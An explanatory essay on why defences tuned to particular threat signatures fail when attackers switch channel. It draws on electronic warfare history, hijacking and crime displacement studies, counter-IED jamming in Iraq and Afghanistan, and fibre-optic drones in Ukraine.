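# Why defences built for known threat signatures fail when attackers change channel

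## Signatures, channels and four kinds of defence

Many defences work against one kind of attack. A jammer blocks radio links, and a flare draws off a heat-seeking missile. Attackers sometimes respond by intensifying the same attack, but they may also switch to another kind, and then a defence can work as designed and still fail to protect. Armed forces have dealt with this problem since at least the Second World War, mostly in electronic warfare, the military use and denial of radio, radar and infrared signals. Engineers who defend machine-learning systems now face a version of it.

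A household burglar alarm has the same weakness. A magnet sits on the door and a switch on the frame, and the siren sounds when the door opens and separates them. If a burglar cuts the glass out of a window instead, the magnet doesn't move and the siren stays silent. The alarm is still working, and a more sensitive switch would make no difference.

A *channel* is the physical or informational path by which an attacker senses, receives commands, becomes detectable or has an effect. Radio, heat, sound and magnetism are all channels. For a program that analyses images, each type of change to an image is a channel. In the house, the door is one channel and the window pane is another.

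A *signature* is the measurable pattern by which someone recognises an object or an attack on a given channel. Thermal-imaging engineers use the term more narrowly. *Target Signature*, a short reference text, lists the size, wave band and temperature features that distinguish a target from its background. The background matters because a warm engine that stands out on a cold night may vanish against sunlit rock. An object has a separate signature on each channel where someone measures it. A ship, for example, has magnetic, acoustic and radar signatures, and muffling its engines does not change the magnetic one.

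A *tuned defence* is one that its makers designed, trained or tested against named signatures or channels, making no claim about others. Most working defences are tuned to something, so the term is not a criticism. Military equipment is often explicitly tuned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), a US doctrine manual, describes equipment that engineers program to identify and respond to particular threat signatures, and has an appendix on reprogramming it when the threats change.

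A *channel switch* is an attacker's move to a channel on which the defence does not act.

### What a defence can do on a channel

The military term "electronic attack" can mislead here because it names a technique that forces use for defence as well as offence, as the Joint Chiefs note. An aircraft jamming the radar of an incoming missile, for example, is defending itself. *Electronic Protective Measures*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked air power centre, classes jammers and decoys as stand-alone defensive systems, separate from the measures that keep a radio or radar usable under interference. Below, "attacker" means whoever is trying to do harm and "defender" means whoever is trying to prevent it, regardless of who transmits.

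A defender can *deny* a channel by making it useless to the attacker. Jamming does this by sending energy into a receiver so that it cannot recover the wanted signal. The attacker holds the receiver, perhaps in a drone or a bomb's radio trigger, and so can change channel, for instance by steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Sometimes the jamming side wants the attacker to switch. The Joint Chiefs write of "herding an enemy to the use of exploitable systems", which means pushing the enemy from a link the jamming side cannot read to one it can. Rebels in Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus did something similar to the police, whether or not they planned it. *Electronic and Information Warfare*, a 2020 textbook chapter for security engineers, says they damaged the telephone system until the police had to set up radio networks.

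When a defender *detects* on a channel, the defender rather than the attacker holds the sensor, such as a warning receiver in a cockpit, a contact on a door or a classifier on a mail server, and the attacker changes what reaches it. *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), a USAF Test Pilot School training text, describes a wartime case. German ground stations directing bombers over London by voice switched to frequency modulation (FM), then uncommon, on the assumption that the British would not be monitoring it. This was correct at first, but British listeners eventually found the transmissions, and a linguist began giving the pilots false orders on the same frequency.

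To *conceal* is to reduce one's own signature so that the attacker's sensor has little to measure. A defender can do this cheaply by not transmitting, which armed forces call emission control, or at greater expense through stealth, which means shaping and coating an aircraft so that radar detects it only at much shorter range. The attacker can respond by sensing a different signature or by sensing from a different position. For example, some stealth aircraft steer to keep their least reflective side towards each hostile radar they have identified. *Electronic and Information Warfare* describes a passive system that counters this by tracking aircraft from the reflections of ordinary television and radio broadcasts. The system has no transmitter of its own, so the pilot has no hostile radar to steer in response to.

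*Deception* leaves the attacker's sensor working but feeds it something false. Flares are the familiar example, and decoys (objects made to produce the signature of a real target or weapon) do the same on radar. Again, the attacker holds the sensor and can change what it measures, but deception has an advantage over jamming because the victim may see no reason to switch. In 1940 German bombers navigated by flying between two radio beams, one carrying dots and the other dashes, with a steady tone in the middle. The British could have jammed the receivers, but according to the USAF Test Pilot School, they expected the Germans to abandon a jammed system, so they strengthened one side of the beam to pull the aircraft off course. German crews grew suspicious, but their superiors insisted that the beams were infallible. The school's text claims that very few bombs hit their assigned targets for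 the next two months, but gives no figures. The reasoning holds without them, because an operator may follow a clean false tone for weeks but would know from noise that the channel had gone.

A missile's sensor belongs to the attacker, who changes channel by fitting a different one. A classifier does the sensing for the defender, so an attacker changes channel by giving it a different kind of input.

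### Attacks that look like a switch

Defences fail in other ways too, and people readily confuse three of them with a channel switch.

An attacker can mount a stronger attack on the same channel. A radar facing a jammer can send pulses less often and dwell longer on the target, which strengthens the echo but reduces precision somewhat. Engineers call this burn-through. The radar still relies on the echo that the jammer was built to hide, and the defender can respond by increasing the jammer's power. *Electronic and Information Warfare* quotes a Cold War saying about this contest: "he with the most watts wins".

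Another is saturation by numbers. On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 791 British bombers raiding Hamburg dropped chaff, strips of metal foil that reflect radar. According to the USAF Test Pilot School, the foil looked like some 12,000 aircraft on German radar. British losses fell from 5.4 to 1.5 per cent. Chaff is also deception, since each cloud of foil passes for an aircraft. But the defenders were monitoring the right channel, and they failed because it held more apparent targets than they could sort.

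An attack on the defence's own mechanism is the hardest kind to tell apart from a channel switch. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, home in on a radar's transmissions. In the Second World War, Allied aircraft carried beacons that answered a radio challenge to identify them as friendly, and German air defenders discovered that they could trigger the beacons to find the aircraft. Attacks like these work only while the defence is on, because a missile can't follow a silent radar and nobody can trigger a beacon that is switched off. A channel switch works even when the defence is off, just as the burglar can get in through the window whether or not the door alarm is on.

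The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More power may beat a stronger attack, extra capacity may absorb a flood, and a radar crew can turn its transmitter on and off to misdirect a missile. If the attacker switches channel, these remedies only strengthen a defence that the attacker has already bypassed.

### A radio that moves to another frequency

Suppose a defender jams a drone's control link in one narrow band. The operator could retune to a frequency outside that band or replace the radio with a cable. Retuning is the smaller change, since the link still uses radio and perhaps even the same handset. But both can be put in the same class, because either way the jammer keeps transmitting in a band that nobody is using.

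Defining a channel by what the defence acts on settles such cases. A radio that retunes from one band to the next changes channel if the jammer covers only the first band, but not if the jammer covers every frequency the radio can tune to.

In frequency hopping, a transmitter and receiver jump together from frequency to frequency in a pseudorandom order that only they know. A typical soldier's radio hops 50 to 500 times a second. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, classes hopping as electronic protection, meaning a way of keeping one's own link working. A jammer fixed on one frequency can disrupt the link only in the brief moments when the radios use that frequency. To disrupt it more, the jammer must either follow each hop, which requires fast equipment close by, or spread its power over much of the band.

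The cost of spreading is easy to work out. *Electronic and Information Warfare* takes a signal of 100 bits per second spread over 10 megahertz. The ratio of the two, called the process gain, is

10⁷ / 10² = 10⁵, or 50 decibels.

Allowing for losses, a jammer needs to deliver nearly 100,000 times the power of the signal before the link fails. The largest ratio of jamming power to signal power that the link can tolerate is called its jamming margin.

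Each hop is a brief channel switch relative to the fixed jammer. For a jammer that covers the whole band, the hopper stays on the same channel, although hopping makes it much harder to jam. The hopper also stays on the same channel relative to a direction-finding receiver that sweeps the band, and hopping does little against it because the receiver will usually pick up the signal wherever it lands. Whether the same hopping counts as a channel switch therefore depends on what the particular defence stops.

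If a channel is defined as whatever the defence acts on, it must be identified from the defence's design and tests before an attack. Otherwise, "the defence failed because the attacker switched channel" may mean only that the defence failed where it did not work. A jammer, for example, has a stated band, which allows a prediction that an attacker outside that band will get through. The prediction can turn out to be false, because the jamming may spill over. Whether another channel is open to the attacker, and whether switching is worthwhile, are questions of fact that the definition does not settle.

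Armed forces plan for such moves in advance. The Joint Chiefs define *wartime reserve modes* as equipment characteristics and procedures that help if the opposing commander does not know of them beforehand, but that he could exploit or neutralise if he did. A reserve mode is in effect a planned channel switch, useful as long as the other side has not tuned its defences to it.

### Countermeasures and counter-countermeasures

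A countermeasure is any device or technique meant to make an enemy's activity less effective. A counter-countermeasure restores the effectiveness that the countermeasure reduced. The US Army's *FM 24-33*, a manual on communications techniques, describes electronic counter-countermeasures as actions that retain one's own effective use of the spectrum. The two terms differ only in the order of the moves, and the exchange can continue for several rounds.

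*Electronic and Information Warfare* describes one such exchange between a radar guiding weapons at an aircraft and the aircraft's jammer. Many radars use a range gate, circuitry that accepts only echoes from a certain span of distances. The jammer sends false echoes stronger than the true one, captures the receiver, and then shifts their timing until the real aircraft lies outside the gate. The radar can counter this by varying the timing of its pulses at random. The jammer then has to wait for each pulse, so its false echoes can only make the aircraft seem farther away than it is. The radar can also use a tracker that responds only to the first echo to arrive, but the jammer can counter that by transmitting with enough power to capture the circuit that sets the receiver's sensitivity.

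All of this happens on one channel, the arrival time of a radio echo. Each side gets better at using or disrupting that channel without switching to another.

The contest over chaff went differently. Crews cut the foil strips to half the wavelength of the radar they want to confuse, so chaff is literally a tuned defence. The strips slow almost to a stop soon after release. A Doppler radar measures a target's speed from the change in frequency of the echo, so it can fairly easily distinguish drifting foil from a moving aircraft. Both radars use radio, but chaff imitates an aircraft's presence and not its speed, so by the rule above the move to Doppler is a channel switch. However, Doppler works better with continuous waves than with pulses, which makes it difficult to use random pulse timing, one of the radar's protections against jamming. Aircrews often drop chaff precisely to force a radar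 into Doppler mode.

### Learned classifiers

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, and that developers train on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although its true class stays the same. For example, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a bus as an ostrich. Developers often defend a classifier by generating such examples during training and teaching it the correct labels, which produces a tuned defence. The channel here is the perturbation type, meaning the family of alterations the attacker uses, such as faint changes to every pixel or a rotation of the whole picture. A larger change of the same type is a stronger attack, and a change of another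 type may be a channel switch. This is less certain than for a jammer, whose band is listed on its specification sheet, because nobody writes down what a trained classifier responds to. Its developers know which alterations they trained and tested it on, but they have to experiment to find out how far the protection extends beyond them.

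## When an attacker gains by changing channel

A gap in a defence does no harm until an attacker uses it, and not every attacker will. The argument that a tuned defence drives attackers to another channel rests on four premises:

1. The attacker can reach the goal by more than one channel.
2. The defence acts on only some of those channels.
3. The attacker can find out which ones.
4. The attacker gains more from switching than the switch costs.

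An attacker who weighs benefits against drawbacks will switch channel when all four premises are true. But each premise concerns a particular attacker facing a particular defence, so it may not be true in every case.

### Where the premises fail

Some attackers can achieve their goal through only one kind of attack. According to Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the main aim of people who hijacked American airliners until 1972 was free transport to Cuba. Some had political reasons and others were escaping prosecution. Kidnapping a diplomat would not have got them there. But a group that wants publicity for its cause can take hostages on an aircraft, in an embassy or on a street.

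A defence may also cover more than its specification suggests. An airport metal detector responds only to metal, but Landes points out that screening also made bluffing harder. If a passenger claims in mid-flight to have a bomb, the crew has reason to ask how it got past the search. Real weapons without metal could still get past the detectors. The economist Todd Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that attackers switched channel by replacing metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of inflammable liquid.

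The attacker also has to know, or guess, what the defence doesn't cover. Metal detectors are in plain view. From 1970, the major US airlines used a behavioural profile to decide whom to screen. The profile was supposed to be secret, but Landes could list several of its dozen or so features from published work, such as being a man between 15 and 55, having a one-way ticket and paying in cash. Sandler notes that press reports of a new method let other groups copy it, so one attacker's discovery can help many others. An attacker facing a learned classifier may be able to automate the search for what it misses.

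Attackers can also overestimate how far a measure reaches and leave unprotected targets alone. Criminologists call this *diffusion of benefits*, meaning that crime falls in places or forms the measure does not cover. It is the opposite of displacement, in which some of the blocked attacks reappear elsewhere.

Finally, the switch may not be worth making. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket to steal the odd item when his local one tightens its security. According to the guide, offenders keep to places, targets and methods they know, and a new method takes time to learn and carries risks they can't judge well. Career criminals and addicts are more likely than opportunists to make the effort.

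All this assumes that attackers respond when an attack becomes harder or riskier. Hijackers are a hard test of that assumption, because courts sent 17 of the roughly 72 adults caught by police to mental institutions. If disturbed people ignored the risks, their share should have risen once screening had deterred everyone else. Landes found that it did not rise, with 15 of 60 before 1973 and 2 of 12 afterwards. The second group is tiny, but it gives no sign that disturbed people were harder to deter.

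### The attacker's payoff

The last premise is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose that an attempt on channel *i* succeeds with probability q_i, that success is worth V to the attacker, and that each attempt costs c_i whether or not it succeeds. The attacker's expected gain per attempt is then

q_i V − c_i.

The attacker picks the channel where this value is highest, or gives up if no channel has a value above zero. A defender can lower the value by reducing q or raising c. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes the purpose of defensive measures against terrorism in the same two terms.

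Here is an invented example with V = 100 and two channels. The defence acts only on channel A.

| Channel | Chance of success (q) | Cost per attempt (c) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the defence | 0.8 | 10 | 70 |
| A, after the defence | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| B, before and after | 0.6 | 20 | 40 |

Before the defence, the attacker uses A. Afterwards, A yields nothing on average, so the attacker moves to B. Anyone who tests the defence on A will correctly report that the chance of success there has fallen by seven eighths, from 0.8 to 0.1. But the attacker's overall chance of success has fallen only from 0.8 to 0.6.

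Field results can mislead even more than the test. Over 100 attempts, the attacker used to succeed 80 times on A and now succeeds 60 times on B. An evaluator who counts only attacks on A sees successes drop from 80 to zero and credits the defence with preventing 80. The defence prevented only 20, and the other 60, three quarters of the apparent gain, were displaced to B.

The attacker is still worse off, because an attempt that used to yield 70 now yields 40. That loss of 30 is the gap between the best channel and the next best, and no defence of A can cause a larger loss to an attacker who can switch freely. Once the chance of success on A falls below 0.5, A yields less than 40 and the attacker switches channel, so improving A's defence further has no effect.

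A weaker defence can do better. If the defender had cut the chance of success on A only to 0.55, A would still yield 45, so the attacker would stay there and succeed 55 times in 100 instead of 60. Few defenders know an attacker's costs well enough to aim for this, but the British reasoned similarly in 1940, when they bent the German navigation beams instead of jamming them.

So far switching has been free. Suppose instead that moving to B takes a one-off outlay of 400 for equipment and training. B yields 40 more per attempt than A does under the defence, so *n* attempts repay the outlay only if

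40*n* > 400,

that is, beyond ten attempts. An attacker who plans five would lose 200 by switching. One who plans a hundred comes out 3,600 ahead, or 36 per attempt, almost as if the switch had been free. A one-off switching cost therefore stops occasional attackers and barely slows persistent ones. It also shrinks when attackers share what they learn, since the first group pays to develop a method and the rest pay only to copy it.

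Other switching costs recur with every attempt, such as the weight of the cable on a drone controlled through optical fibre. These belong in c_i, and making more attempts does not lower their average. To judge whether persistent attackers will switch, a defender should look mainly at these costs.

To judge a defence, an evaluator therefore has to count successes on every channel open to the attacker, for long enough that the attacker has time to switch. A defence that prompts a switch may still have helped, because the attacker has moved to a channel that was previously second best. The model gives every success the same value, but a success on B may do the defender more harm than one on A.

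### Metal detectors and hijacking

Airport screening is the classic test of this reasoning. Landes counted 124 hijackings of US airliners from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts. On 5 January 1973 US airlines began to search all passengers and their carry-on luggage under a federal order. There was one hijacking that year and ten more by the third quarter of 1976.

To find out how much of the fall was due to deterrence, Landes ran regressions on the number of hijackings in each quarter and, separately, on the time between one hijacking and the next. His explanatory variables included the probability of arrest, the probability of prison after arrest and the length of sentences. He then took the relationships that held up to the end of 1972 and used them to forecast the following years as if nobody had introduced universal screening and the probability of arrest had stayed at its 1972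 level of 0.81. The forecasts came to between 41 and 60 hijackings more than the 11 that took place. (His closing summary puts the upper figure at 67.)

He attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction to the screening stage and the rest to the greater likelihood of arrest once a hijacking had begun. Part of that second share may be due to a February 1973 treaty in which Cuba and the United States agreed to extradite or punish hijackers.

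Landes also considered whether hijacking had simply been a fad. He added hijackings outside the United States to the regressions as a measure of the fad's intensity, and the estimated effect of arrest remained largely unchanged. American deterrence had no significant effect on foreign hijackings, as one would expect if the American figures reflected American policy. Screening cost $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred. By these estimates it worked, but Landes counted only hijackings, which correspond to channel A in the example.

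*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) extended the count to other kinds of attack. It used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and vector autoregression with intervention analysis. This method predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of all the types, and adds a term that takes effect on the date of a new policy. If kidnappings rise after that date by more than past attacks would predict, the term measures the difference.

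They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and, less predictably, incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and hostage-taking away from aircraft, such as kidnappings and sieges. Sandler's later paper gives the main effects as 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more of these other hostage incidents, and 7 more assassinations.

The estimates show 14 fewer hijackings and 19 more attacks of other kinds, which were often deadlier, but the new attacks may not simply have replaced the old ones. The equations cannot separate the detectors' effect from that of anything else that altered terrorism from early 1973 onwards. It is also doubtful that the missing hijackers and the new kidnappers were the same people. Sandler puts the worldwide average before the detectors at just over 16 hijackings a quarter. Landes's totals for hijackings of every kind, American and foreign,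 average about 15 a quarter for 1968 to 1972, so Sandler's count probably includes the people who only wanted a flight to Cuba. If the 1993 estimates rest on a similar count, many of those 14 hijackers had no reason to take up kidnapping, and the rise in other attacks came at least partly from elsewhere.

The US began fortifying its embassies in October 1976, with a similar result on a smaller scale. According to Sandler, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomatic and military staff outside the secured compounds increased.

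Later work has not settled the size of the effect. In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, they found that tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 7 more attacks of other kinds. Both changes were statistically significant, but the combined change was not, so the pooled data don't establish whether terrorism rose or fell overall. Four of the studies also drew on the same period, 1968 to 1988, so the five don't separately confirm the result.

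Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, came closer to following the attackers themselves. They used a different database and looked only at terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. These groups showed a complicated mixture of displacement and diffusion across methods, targets and weapons, rather than simply replacing hijackings with kidnappings. Hsu's earlier dissertation, *Unstoppable?* (2011), examined three counterterrorism measures and found that they mostly worked without displacement. The direction of the shift that Enders and Sandler reported is plausible and agrees with the pooled studies, but the near one-for-one exchange looks less certain.

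### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have far more cases to work with. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. Many of the evaluators had looked for displacement in several forms, so the review covers 572 separate examinations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing tabulates the results:

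| What might have changed | Times examined | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactics | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement appeared in about a quarter of the examinations, and diffusion was just as common. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to nearby areas, on average, than the measure prevented. For example, after banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and evaluators found no sign that the robbers had turned to banks or other victims.

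Nearly half of the examinations concern place, however, and a burglar who moves to the next street is still using the same channel. Changes of tactics or of offence are closer to a channel switch. In those two rows combined, displacement was still the exception, appearing in 47 of 189 examinations (25 per cent), but it was more common than diffusion, which appeared in 28 (15 per cent). Diffusion matches displacement in the totals only because it was so common in studies of place.

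The evidence on tactics is also thin. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident judgement.

A later review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, covers studies published up to March 2021. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55 per cent) and of diffusion in 30 of 33. CREST counted each study once, so a study that checked five forms of displacement and found one counts as positive. The earlier review would have counted it as one positive and four negatives, so the 55 per cent does not mean that displacement has doubled since 2009.

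Here too, most of the evidence concerned changes of location. CREST found displacement of tactics in only three studies, two on burglary and one on piracy. Another of its cases is a channel switch. After the port of Rotterdam strengthened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or supplying valid access cards, which get people past even improved barriers.

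The most recent overview, *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), draws on 17 systematic reviews and concludes that place-based measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. This finding strongly supports putting police or lighting where crime is concentrated, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a measure blocks a method of committing crime.

### How both findings can be right

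The two bodies of research measure different things. The 26 per cent is the share of examinations in which reviewers saw some sign of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that came back. Enders and Sandler estimated numbers of attacks. A defence can do some good even if it displaces most of what it blocks. In the invented example, three quarters of the blocked successes reappeared, but the total still fell.

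The attackers differ as well. The shoplifter expects a small reward, has little reason to learn a new method and can easily stop. A terrorist organisation may plan many attacks over several years, can train people for a new kind of attack, and often has a goal that several kinds would serve. With a switching cost of 400, the shoplifter never reaches the eleventh attempt, while the terrorist organisation soon passes it. A single measure can face both sorts of attacker. When the detectors arrived, a hijacker bound for Cuba could give up while a political group moved on to kidnapping, so an average of their responses would not describe either one.

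Crime researchers may also miss displacement when offenders move to places that supply no data or to offences that victims seldom report, a risk that the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges. Studies of terrorism that rely on the date of a policy may instead overestimate displacement, because they attribute any later rise in other attacks to the policy, even if something else caused it.

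The crime averages are therefore a poor guide to whether an army in a long war will change channel. An army makes the same kind of attack thousands of times, so it can recover almost any one-off investment in switching, and its units can copy whatever works. It may still hold back if the second channel takes extra resources for every attack or is much worse than the first.

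## Jamming radio links: roadside bombs and fibre-optic drones

Twice in this century, attackers in a long war have turned away from radio after the other side began jamming it on a large scale. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan changed how they set off roadside bombs, and crews in Ukraine and Lebanon now steer many of their drones through a fibre-optic cable. Both groups attacked often enough to justify the one-off expense and effort of switching, so what mattered was the burden that recurred with every attack.

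### How far a jammer reaches

A radio receiver can recover a signal only if it is strong enough relative to everything else in the same band. The receiver for a drone's control link is on the drone, so whether jamming works depends on how much power reaches the drone from the jammer and how much from the operator.

In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator and the jammer use equal antennas, the other factors cancel, and the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

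J/S = (P_J / P_T) × (d_T / d_J)²

where P_J and P_T are the powers of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_T are their distances from the drone.

Suppose the jammer has ten times the operator's power and the operator is 5 km from the drone. Jamming and signal are equally strong when

10 × (5 / d_J)² = 1, so d_J = 5 × √10 ≈ 15.8 km.

If the link fails at that point, the jammer can be anywhere within about 16 km of the drone, three times as far away as the operator. The ratio of jamming to signal rises steeply as the drone approaches a target with a jammer beside it. When the drone is 5 km from the operator and 500 m from the jammer, the jamming is 1,000 times as strong as the signal.

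Both sides can change these figures without leaving radio:

| Situation | Distance within which the link fails |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 15.8 km |
| The jammer splits its power evenly over ten bands | 5 km |
| The crew puts a relay of the same power 1 km from the drone | 3.2 km |
| The link tolerates jamming 100 times as strong as its signal | 1.6 km |

These are free-space distances, and hills and buildings weaken both signals unevenly. The drone also sends video back to a receiver with the operator, so the jammer's distance from the operator matters for that link.

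None of this applies when a drone is controlled through a glass fibre. The commands travel as light inside the fibre, so the drone has no control antenna for the jammer's energy to enter. The formula compares two radio signals at one receiver, which this control link doesn't have, so increasing the jammer's power would not disrupt it.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

*Military equipment (post-conflict)*, part of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report, records that in October 2004 British defence intelligence estimated that about 75 per cent of improvised bombs in Iraq were radio-controlled. Wire-triggered bombs were still fairly uncommon, but the analysts read their growing number as a "concerted attempt" to get round jamming. They expected better jammers to lead to more use of other triggers. Because this was a prediction, it is better evidence of a channel switch than an explanation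 after the event would be.

By November 2008 the United States had fielded over 37,000 jammers and spent more than $2.3 billion on jamming, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008). Spending on that organisation (JIEDDO) and its predecessors had reached nearly $14 billion. *Warfighter Support* (2009), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts appropriations through the 2009 fiscal year at over $16 billion.

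In 2008 JIEDDO's director, Thomas Metz, said that militants in both wars had switched from mobile phones and similar radio triggers to command wires and pressure plates. CBS News' *Roadside Bombs Less Complex, More Vexing*, which reported his briefing, attributes some of the shift to better American technology. JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) says that insurgents in Afghanistan preferred bombs set off by the victim, usually through a pressure plate, from March 2007.

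Pellerin (2011), in *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan*, reported from a briefing by Metz's successor that fertiliser-based bombs and pressure-plate devices accounted for 70 per cent of bomb attacks in Afghanistan by early 2011, and wire and remote control for a very small share. This figure and the British one from 2004 cannot show a change over time, because they come from different countries and insurgent groups. Methods also varied within Afghanistan, with command wires more common in the east, where the Haqqani network was the main opponent, than in the south.

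The new triggers had drawbacks for the insurgents. Metz pointed out that burying a pressure plate takes longer, which gives troops more time to notice someone doing it. A pressure plate also goes off under whoever drives over it, so the bomber can no longer choose the victim or the moment. The insurgents evidently accepted these drawbacks, which recur with every bomb. The switch was not clearly an improvement for the troops, because Metz said the simpler bombs were harder to find, and JIEDDO's report ranks command-wire and suicide bombs as the most lethal in Afghanistan relative to their number.

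Jamming also caused problems for the forces that used it. Wilson (2007), in *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan*, a briefing for Congress, describes jammers that disrupted other American electronic systems and cut the control links of American drones. Even a jammer that works leaves the bomb in place, and the House committee notes that the troops may drive on without knowing about it and that it may then injure somebody else.

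### Did the jammers save lives?

JIEDDO's preferred measure, the number of bombs per coalition casualty, suggests that the whole effort worked. In June 2003, each bomb caused more than one casualty on average, but by the end of 2008 insurgents had to plant more than nine bombs to cause one. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, gives a different range for Iraq, from five attacks per casualty to 20, and attributes the improvement to armour and jammers together.

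The House committee was sceptical of this ratio of bombs to casualties. The ratio also improves with better armour, more surveillance and more tips from the public, none of which involves jamming. It can even improve when casualties don't fall. If attackers go from 100 bombs with one casualty each to 900 bombs with one casualty for every nine, there are still 100 casualties.

Total casualties are also hard to interpret. In Iraq, coalition casualties from these bombs had fallen by September 2008 to 9 per cent of their level two years earlier, but over the same period the US had sent more troops, many Sunni groups had changed sides and the main Shia militia had declared a ceasefire. In Afghanistan, such casualties nearly doubled in the year to September 2008. American forces used jammers in both countries, so something else must explain much of the difference.

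Evaluators could have learned more by tracking how bombs were triggered. The House committee reports that by late 2008 JIEDDO had only recently begun to track changes in trigger type and compare them with the arrival of new equipment. Without such a record, evaluators could mistake a fall in radio-triggered bombs for a fall in the overall threat.

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) uses the largest set of records, which covers 94,679 declassified reports of bomb-related events in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. Of the bombs insurgents planted, 36,681 exploded and troops neutralised 43,420, an explosion rate of 46 per cent. The rate did not change substantially over the nine years. Bombs that exploded were also about as harmful to coalition forces at the end as at the beginning, while the casualty rate among Afghan forces rose slightly.

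The study nevertheless argues that the spending was not necessarily wasted. In its model, the insurgents' chance of success is

A / (A + D),

where A is their attacking capability and D is the defenders' capability. If both start at 1, the chance is one half. If A doubles and D does not, it rises to two thirds. If both double, it stays at one half. A flat success rate can therefore conceal a defence that is preventing a rise.

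That is a good reason not to read the flat rate as proof of failure, but the rate would also be flat if neither side's efforts made any difference, so it doesn't prove success. The records also start late for a test of jamming, because pressure plates were already the preferred trigger by March 2007 and jammers therefore played little part in most of the nine years covered. The figures do show that the troops didn't gain a lasting advantage over the bombs that replaced the radio-controlled ones.

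### From new frequencies to a cable

Most of the drones at issue in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that an operator steers by live video from an onboard camera. Radio-controlled ones depend on a link that the enemy can find and jam. Ukrainska Pravda's January 2025 account, *A weapon entirely immune to jamming*, describes how jamming teams listened for the frequencies in use and sent a powerful signal on them, often bringing a drone down a hundred metres short of its target.

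At first the crews stayed with radio, setting up relays and signal amplifiers and repeatedly changing frequency. The jamming teams covered more frequencies and placed their antennas more carefully. Neither side won outright, but by January 2025 even experienced operators needed several attempts to hit a target.

Engineers saw two ways around jamming. One was machine vision, in which software on the drone locks on to the target and steers the last few hundred metres without the operator. The other was to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool as it flies. In early 2024 most expected machine vision to win, because the drawbacks of a cable were obvious, and that summer Ukraine announced its first state tender for such drones.

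Machine vision disappointed at first, partly because some manufacturers sent drones to the front with weak guidance software. It also replaced the radio link only for the last part of the flight. According to Oleksii Babenko, head of the drone maker Vyriy Drone, Russian jammers stood along the route and not near the target, so an operator could lose the drone before the camera had anything to lock on to. Babenko's company responded by extending the lock-on range to over a kilometre and adding a cruise-control function to carry the drone through jamming on the way.

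A fibre-optic cable protects the link from jamming for the whole flight. Soviet anti-tank missiles had used guidance wires in the 1970s, and both sides showed prototype fibre-optic drones in 2023. One Ukrainian manufacturer, Smart Electronics Group, says it offered the army one early that year and found no interest. Radio drones still worked, and a spool with its signal chip cost up to $2,500. Russia mass-produced fibre-optic drones first, with Chinese factories as suppliers. By January 2025 the spool cost about $500 and the cheapest complete fibre-optic drones about $700.

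If a radio drone costs $400 and one in five gets through the jamming, each hit costs $2,000. At the 2023 price, the spool alone cost more than that, so a fibre drone would have been more expensive per hit even if it never missed. At $700, a fibre drone is cheaper per hit if it succeeds more than 35 per cent of the time. Jamming had raised the cost per hit of radio drones, and mass production had made fibre drones cheaper. The $400 and the one in five are assumptions, but this conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values.

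### Kursk

Russia began using fibre-optic drones in the spring of 2024, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. They first appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine supplied those troops along a single road from Sumy to Sudzha. Vlad Sutea, an open-source intelligence analyst writing for the Atlantic Council in early 2026, says that Russian fibre drones watched the routes and struck supply trucks, troop carriers and some Abrams tanks. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio Sutea calls unprecedented. Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025.

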